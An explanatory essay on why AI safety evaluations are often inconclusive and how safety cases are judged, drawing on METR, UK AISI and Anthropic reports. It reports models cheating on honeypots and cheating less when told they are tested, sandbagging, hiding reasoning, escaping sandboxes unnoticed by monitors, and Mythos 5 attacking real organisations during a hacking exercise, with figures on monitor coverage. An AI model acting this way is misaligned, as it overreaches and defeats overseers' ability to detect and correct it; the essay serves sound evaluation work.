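A developer usually tests for several dangerous abilities, and each test can be wrong. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, have about a 40% chance of at least one error. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests would then have an error rate of 0.5%, and showing that a behaviour occurs in less than 1% of attempts would take 528 attempts with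 no occurrence, instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the Bonferroni and Simes corrections to claims that several abilities are absent.

Whether a developer needs a correction for multiple tests depends on what it wants to claim. It needs one if it publishes a list of ten abilities that the model lacks and wants at most a 5% chance that anything on the list is wrong. It may not need one for a release decision. Bhardwaj's rule for a set of tests gives an overall pass only if every test passes, and an overall fail if any test fails. Under a rule like that, a model with one ability above its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, however many other tests there are, because it still has to pass the test for that ability.

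The bigger problem for the release decision is then that safe models often don't pass. If a model's true rate is 0.1% on each of ten tasks, and testers run 299 attempts at each, the model passes all ten only 5% of the time. With 1,000 attempts at each, it passes about 96% of the time. A developer that tests for more categories of danger without running more attempts at each task should expect more inconclusive verdicts, even if its models are no more dangerous.

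### Trials that are not independent

These figures assume that attempts are independent. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean run of 299 prompts then counts as about 88 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound from 1% to roughly 3.3%.

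Attempts by a skilled attacker are even less independent. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial, because another expert starting again might take a completely different route. Counting each message as a separate trial would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence.

Test results also depend on what testers count. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five per prompt without reporting how many were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate of harmful responses from the report. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, presents a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that handles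 this kind of nesting, of responses within prompts, by modelling the levels of an evaluation explicitly.

### From the test set to the world

A confidence bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that a score on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts the score on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from such a set. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is partly because the test sets are designed to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

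An average rate of harmful responses also doesn't show whether any single prompt works reliably. A model with a rate of 0.5% might respond harmfully at unpredictable times, or it might do so every time for one prompt in 200. In the second case, an attacker who finds such a prompt can share it, and it will work for everyone. To limit that danger, a developer has to make claims about the worst prompt that attackers are likely to find, and random sampling from a test set is a poor way to look for it.

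More trials do not help with this, or with a model that deliberately underperforms. The next section covers such causes of doubt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

### Very rare failures

A low success rate can still mean many incidents. If people attempt a task a million times a year and the model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, it succeeds a thousand times. Keeping the number to about one a year requires a rate of one in a million, which would take about three million trials without a success to show. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would therefore cost roughly $15,000 to $45,000, and ruling out one in a million would cost $15 million to $45 million, excluding the cost of checking the results.

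Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit has the same problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether testing faster than real time would help. It does if the system receives few inputs. If a system gets one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would see the first failure after only 16 days on average. Flight controls receive about ten inputs a second, so the permitted failure rate per input is tiny. A popular chatbot has a similar disadvantage, although testers can run many copies of it at once.

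Testers can instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

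A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can trust each repair only after a long run without failures. The same should apply when a developer finds a successful attack, retrains the model to resist it and resumes the test. The earlier clean attempts tested a different model, so counting them towards the 299 assumes that the retraining made nothing worse, which is part of what the test is meant to establish.

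Littlewood and Strigini looked at combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the structure of the system. They concluded that this lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not nearly as high as the most critical systems require. Such a system might well meet the one-in-a-billion requirement even though no one can prove it.

Better tests can provide some of the evidence that more trials cannot. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If prompts instead elicit harm from an unsafe model once in a thousand tries, and from a safe one half as often, the same increase would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. But the developer has to know that the team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time,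 and measuring that requires a comparison model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

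## Why AI evaluations often fail to settle the question

Running more trials resolves an inconclusive result when the only problem is chance. It doesn't help if the testers used poor tools, the test has become too easy, or the model behaved differently because it detected the test. The table sorts these causes by what would resolve them.

| Cause | What would resolve it | Would repeating the test help? |
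| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few trials or tasks | More of them | Yes |
| Testers drew out too little of the model's ability | More effort, better tools or more access | No |
| The score no longer tracks the danger | A different test | No |
| The model may have changed its behaviour because of the test | Evidence that doesn't depend on how the model acts when it suspects a test | No |

### Too few tasks

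METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the length of task an AI agent can handle. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the more than one hundred tasks, and METR records how long they take. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

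An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same tasks again would therefore add little information. Suppose there are 30 such tasks, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. Under the correction for related trials in the previous section, six runs of each task give about as much information as 42 independent trials. Sixty runs of each, or 1,800 in total, give only about as much as 45. Using the same 1,800 runs to test 300 such tasks six times each would give about as much as 415.

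Very high reliability is harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated that finding an agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. A board worried about attackers who can try many times would instead want the 1% horizon, the task length at which an agent still succeeds 1% of the time, and measuring that would presumably take just as many tasks.

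Some of the uncertainty comes from errors in METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for these errors might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A reported horizon of ten hours might therefore be only four. Timing more people would probably narrow that range, but running the model more times would not.

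### Weak elicitation

Before measuring a model, METR tries it on a small separate set of tasks. It chooses a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model was allowed enough text to work with. These choices affect the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that better scaffolding consistently raised scores on cybersecurity tasks, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

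Outsiders often disagree about whether testers have tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, which software engineers use, though METR's page lists both among the scaffolds it can choose from. Nobody can prove that elicitation has gone far enough, because someone may later find a better method. But a developer could show that its last few improvements to elicitation hardly raised the score, which would be much better evidence than a single attempt with a standard scaffold.

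Outside evaluators may also have too little access to find what the developer missed. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" because it relies solely on the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. A reviewer who has only a report can find a weak argument in it but cannot discover an ability that the company's testers failed to bring out.

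Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst risks may arise during that time. Some risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which an outsider can't learn by sending prompts. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument seems right for these risks. It is weaker for questions that testers can study on the final version, such as whether the released model can explain how to make a toxin.

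Readers of a published evaluation have even less access. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) discuss Claude Mythos Preview. The model came with a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, but key parts of the risk report were redacted and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims. For tests too sensitive to show anyone, even in confidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers narrow the claim. A paper could describe such a result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

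### Tests that models have outgrown

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent solves nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% success at a task length beyond most of the data, so a handful of long tasks determine the estimate. According to the forum post about METR, a 98% success rate on 82 tasks of up to four minutes adds almost no information about a leading model. It proposes adding tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days.

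Adding new tasks would help, but it is slow. To time a five-day task, METR has to pay several skilled people to work on it for five days each, so that the average is reliable. By the time METR finishes, the new tasks may be too easy for the latest models. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

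Many safety tests are deliberately easier than the dangerous task, so they can become uninformative as models improve. If a model can't pass a written exam about pathogens, it probably can't guide someone through making one, so a low score is good evidence of safety. But a high score doesn't prove danger, so once every new model gets one, the exam can no longer settle the question. The developer then needs a harder test, such as an uplift trial in a laboratory, which takes far longer.

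A low score can also stop being good evidence of safety. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of honeypots, which are tasks that give a model a tempting chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of them, and its average rate was about 10%, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did cheat when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5. The improvement appeared mainly on tasks that a model could recognise as traps.

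Sometimes the test is broken. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. Anyone who saw only the failing score might have concluded that the model lacked the skill. The institute also uses an automated monitor to count cheating in its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

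### Models that recognise the test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, concludes that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". It also finds that models distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Running more trials doesn't correct for this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of runs. A thousand more runs would make that estimate more precise, but the rate among users would still be 20%.

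peralice tried to measure the effect directly, by adding one line to the start of a honeypot to say that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model barely reacted, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single honeypot. It is also unclear whether Fable 5.2 took the version without the line for real work. If it did, 34% may be a fair guide to its behavior on similar tasks in ordinary use. If it already half suspected a test, the true rate could be higher.

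Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

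cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair. Suppose the audit found bad behaviour in 2% of transcripts. If awareness had suppressed bad behaviour in every one of the 43%, the rate without awareness could be as high as 45%. If it had only made the model's tone more formal, the rate would still be 2%. A board can't do much with a range that wide.

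Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse, because a model may do things in a simulation that it would avoid in real life. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

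The institute then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

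This model attacked real people because it believed, on bad grounds, that they were simulated, so evaluators can't assume that it would behave well outside a test. If it had been careful about that belief, one could reasonably argue that the attack was no worse than playing a violent video game. Good behaviour in a suspected test is much weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a dangerous model trying to get released would behave well too.

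Anthropic and UK AISI also tested newer models, which behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Either better training or a better ability to recognise tests could explain the improvement. Repeating the same exercise a hundred times wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because the models would behave well under either one. Testers would have to vary how recognisable the exercise is and see whether the behaviour changes, or compare the results with the models' behaviour in ordinary use.

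### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of ability, is a related problem. A model that sandbagged a test of hacking skill would look like one that can't hack. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises what UK AISI knew at the end of 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously. On that evidence, a surprisingly low score is more likely to result from weak elicitation than from sandbagging. This is only limited reassurance, though, because successful sandbagging would leave little evidence.

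In December 2025 UK AISI published *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a test of ten detection methods. One team trained some of a group of models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on a correct solution to the task restored the hidden ability. But it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This ambiguity matters less for a release decision, because the board mainly needs to know what the model can do, and the higher score shows that in either case. It matters more if the board also wants to know whether it can trust the model.

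### Losing sight of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and testers read it for signs that the model has recognised a test or is holding back. This check is becoming less dependable. A system is monitorable to the extent that a monitor, typically another AI model reading its actions and reasoning, can catch it doing something undesirable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

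The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also work out that it is being tested without showing this in its written reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

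In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

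The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is more relevant to how often a model that has already decided to escape would succeed, and the 16% to how often the instruction leads to an escape. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because a model might refuse on principle or because it suspects a test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

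Monitoring still works in many cases. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, and UK AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and OpenAI expects the same. A 2026 study by OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, links better text prediction in early training to better unwritten reasoning, and links reinforcement learning to more control over what the model writes. Both kinds of training are ordinary parts of making models more capable. The study treats unwritten reasoning and control over writing as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the trend than for its speed.

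Transcripts in which a model never mentions being tested are weaker evidence than they were a year or two ago. If a model had to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, such transcripts were a good sign that it hadn't detected the test. A model that can reason without writing could have detected the test without mentioning it.

### One label for several problems

Calling all of these results "inconclusive" suggests that the developer should run more trials, but that is the right response only to the simplest of them. It also suggests that none of the results should change anyone's estimate of the risk, when some of them should. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a power cut stops a test before it produces any results, the figure stays at 10%. Now suppose the test is an exam that every dangerous model would pass, along with half of safe models.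 If the model passes, the result is still inconclusive, but the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 18%.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol for auditing claims that an AI research agent has discovered something. The protocol requires inconclusive verdicts to be labelled with one of two reasons, "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty".

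Two audits were inconclusive for different reasons. Both compared real experimental feedback with uninformative messages to test whether the feedback helped an agent reach its result. To check this method, the auditors also compared two kinds of uninformative message, which required 60 pairs of runs. The audit based on yacht hull data had only 59 usable pairs, so it was inconclusive because it was incomplete. The audit based on radar data had all 60 pairs but was inconclusive because of statistical uncertainty. More data might settle the radar case, while the yacht case needs a complete set of records before anyone can interpret the statistics.

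A safety evaluation would need more than two labels. In another part of each audit, 96 fresh agents tried to reach the same result without the experimental data, and none succeeded. The auditors also ran 45 control trials in which agents had to copy a marker from a file and submit it, and all 45 succeeded. Ning and colleagues note that a control shows only that the operation it tests works. The copying trials show that the agents could read and write files, but not that they searched well for an answer. An agent that copied the marker correctly and then held back on the real task would look the same as one that had tried and failed.

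A safety evaluator would therefore need further labels for results where the test may not have drawn out the model's full ability, where the model has outgrown the test, or where the model may have known it was being tested. More than one label would often apply. A low score on a hacking test might come from a poor scaffold, from sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or from a real lack of skill, and the evaluator may be unable to tell which. In that case, the evaluator can usefully publish a list of the explanations it has not ruled out.

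## How a safety case is judged to be strong enough

A list of explanations that a test has not ruled out is most useful once someone works out which ones matter for the release. In a safety case, the developer explains in writing which ones matter and why, and a reviewer judges whether the argument holds.

### A small case taken apart

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public. The top claim in its safety case is that over the next year the model will not enable a novice to make a known pathogen. Five sub-claims support this claim, and a reviewer can answer "yes", "no" or "not established" to each.

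| Sub-claim | Evidence for "yes" | Grounds for "no" | Grounds for "not established" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A novice who gets no help with certain laboratory steps will fail | Experts agree on which steps are hard | Novices have managed those steps with a textbook | The experts disagree |
| 2. The model gives no real help with those steps | In a large trial, novices do no better with it | Novices do much better with it | The trial had 12 people |
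| 3. The testers drew out as much ability as an attacker could | Their last few improvements barely raised the score | An outside team doubles the score | They tried one scaffold |
| 4. The model did not hold back | Several detection methods find no sign of it | Its written reasoning includes a plan to fail | It solves such problems without written reasoning |
| 5. A year of improvements will not close the gap | Earlier models improved too slowly | A new tool has already closed it | The forecast covers six months |

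The developer also assumes, for instance, that nobody steals the weights and that the filters stay on. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues quantify some of the developer's assumptions, allowing for a year of better prompting and scaffolding and for extra training with more than a tenth of the original computing power.

Five "yes" answers are not enough, because the sub-claims must also together establish the top claim. Here they don't, because all five could be true and a novice could still get help with the hard steps from another company's model and use this one for the easy steps. Gaps like this are harder to see when a developer leaves out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

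If the answer to even one of the reviewer's questions is "no", the argument for safety fails, but this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. For example, the testers may have used a poor scaffold, yet the model may still be unable to help someone with a harmful task. A review of a safety case therefore usually ends in a pass or an inconclusive verdict. A fail requires direct evidence of danger, such as novices who succeed at a harmful task with the model's help.

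A reviewer can also believe a claim that the safety case has not established. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI automating research in its February 2026 risk report. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the risk rating of "very low". It agreed with the rating because it had since run its own evaluations and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. A board told only that METR agreed would not learn that Anthropic's own evidence had fallen short.

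Assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no sign of worrying misuse, but it still raised its February rating for the risk from known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". A reviewer could not have found the gap by reading the February report, because its writers did not know about it.

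### Putting figures on confidence

The most direct way to state confidence is to give each claim a probability. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and the top claim needs all of them. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%, so the reviewer can only be sure that the probability of all five being true is at least 75%. If the doubts are independent, the probability is 77% (0.95⁵). It could be as high as 95%, but only if the claims are either all true or all false. To guarantee 95% for all five together, the reviewer would need 99% confidence in each. Any doubt about whether the five sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim lowers confidence in it further.

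A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has seen no evidence about a claim might say 50%, and so might someone who has seen strong evidence on both sides. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, assigns separate shares to belief, disbelief and ignorance. The first person would assign 100% to ignorance, while the second might assign 45% to belief, 45% to disbelief and 10% to ignorance.

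Splitting the assessment of a claim into shares for belief, disbelief and ignorance fits the three verdicts well. A board could pass a claim if belief reaches the board's standard of proof, fail it if disbelief does, and otherwise call it inconclusive. The share for ignorance then suggests whether more evidence would help.

Ignorance also accumulates when claims are combined. Suppose each of the five claims has 90% belief, 2% disbelief and 8% ignorance. If they are independent, belief that all five are true is 59% (0.9⁵), disbelief is about 10%, and ignorance is about 31%. Subjective logic, a related method from the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, can turn these shares into one probability by dividing the ignorance between belief and disbelief according to a base rate. With a base rate of one half, each claim has a probability of 94%, and all five together have a probability of 73%. The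 73% figure alone would not show that most of the doubt comes from missing evidence.

None of these methods gives the reviewer a source for the initial numbers. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the techniques could give implausible results and advised against relying on them for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

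In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on confidence in an AI safety case. Their case argued that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found the confidence hard to quantify, but the attempt exposed weaknesses in the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts. The estimates could still be inaccurate, because language models may share the same blind spots.

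### Looking for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues built on Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that starts with reasons for doubt, called defeaters, instead of numbers. A defeater can apply to a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. In the small case, a reviewer might object that the "novices" in the trial were biology students. The developer could show that the students had never worked in a laboratory, run the trial again with different people, or narrow the claim. It could also leave the doubt unresolved and explain why it is too small to matter. The case is ready when the developer has responded to every defeater in one of these ways.

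A developer can see what to do next from an open defeater, but not from a figure of 77%. Having no open defeaters means little, though, if nobody looked hard for them, just as 20 failed attempts mean little if the testers used clumsy prompts. A board should therefore ask who searched, for how long and with what access.

Some defeaters also cannot be resolved. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it objected that Claude Opus 4 might do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. This lowered METR's confidence slightly. METR did not refute the objection, but it still accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. That seems reasonable for a weak model, but the same argument will be less convincing for a stronger one.

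### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most detailed public example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model used only internally. The worry is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, the model could sabotage safety research, poison the training data of later models or copy its own weights to outside computers.

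Anthropic makes eight main claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Claims 2 to 6 cover three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

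| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm | Would someone prevent the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Yes | Expected harm "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No main claim | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Part of Claim 4 | Expected harm "low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes to harm is sufficient. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low.

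Anthropic's formula multiplies likelihoods that are expressed in words. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks "very low", "low" and "medium" risk are not strictly defined, which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". The words could cover a wide range of probabilities. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for a probability of 5–20%, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything up to 10%. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 10% chance that pervasive misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that someone prevents the harm. The chance that it exists and nobody prevents the harm is then 4%. If "very unlikely" meant 0.1%, the result would be 0.04%. A board might well approve a release at 0.04% that it would refuse at 4%.

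### How the words combine

Anthropic offers four lines of support for Claim 3, each weaker than the claim itself. It considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its alignment assessment. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models or the way it trained the models being assessed. It argues that the four together make pervasive misalignment "very unlikely".

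Combining the four reasons can be valid because each supports the conclusion separately, so they don't all have to hold. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each "unlikely" alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" to 35%. If the four reasons are independent, two of each together lower it to 1.8%.

But if the models could hide misalignment, Anthropic would see the same reassuring evidence whether or not they were misaligned. If there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and all four reasons would be worthless in that case, the probability of pervasive misalignment rises to about 6.6%, nearly four times as high. More evidence of the same sort could never bring it below 5%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1, and lists stronger covert abilities among the limitations of its analysis.

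Claim 1 rests partly on evidence that models are bad at reasoning without writing down the steps and at keeping things out of what they write. The UK AI Security Institute found in December that newer models are getting better at both, so the claim will be harder to support in the next report.

Claim 5 depends on monitoring. For harm inside the company that staff could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts, that monitors would cover many of them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. One monitor reads a random 25% of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If each attempt has an independent chance of being sampled, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten attempts in the first kind of traffic. In the second kind, the chance is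 2%, and reaching 95% would take about 1,500 attempts. A second stage then removes false alarms, but Mowshowitz notes that in two cases it also removed most of the real alarms.

Mowshowitz offers a counterexample to the claim that staff would likely notice. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of old records, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. The case shows that a model can do something serious where nobody is watching closely, though one counterexample doesn't refute a claim about what is likely.

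Anthropic concludes from its claims that the covered risk is "very low", but rates it "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents. In one of these, a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked real organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. In Assurance 2.0's terms, the incident was an open defeater. Raising the rating one step was more cautious than ignoring the incident, but nothing in the argument shows why one step was enough.

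Mowshowitz strongly disagrees that the arguments still support "very low", partly because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that "very low" describes only misalignment that arises naturally, which is what most of its analysis covers, but then it wouldn't be a rating for misalignment as a whole. Mowshowitz would rate the overall risk as at least "low", and leans towards "medium".

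Reading the argument also made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed these were the best Anthropic could find. That inference is sensible when the developer is capable, because a weak case is then some evidence that a strong one does not exist.

### Cases written to reassure

A developer that has already decided a system is safe may write the safety case to confirm it. In 2005, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the 2005 case had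 assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and useful to the people who operate the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to change how the people writing them thought. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A bad safety case can do harm, as the Nimrod's did by letting people believe that someone had checked the aircraft was safe.

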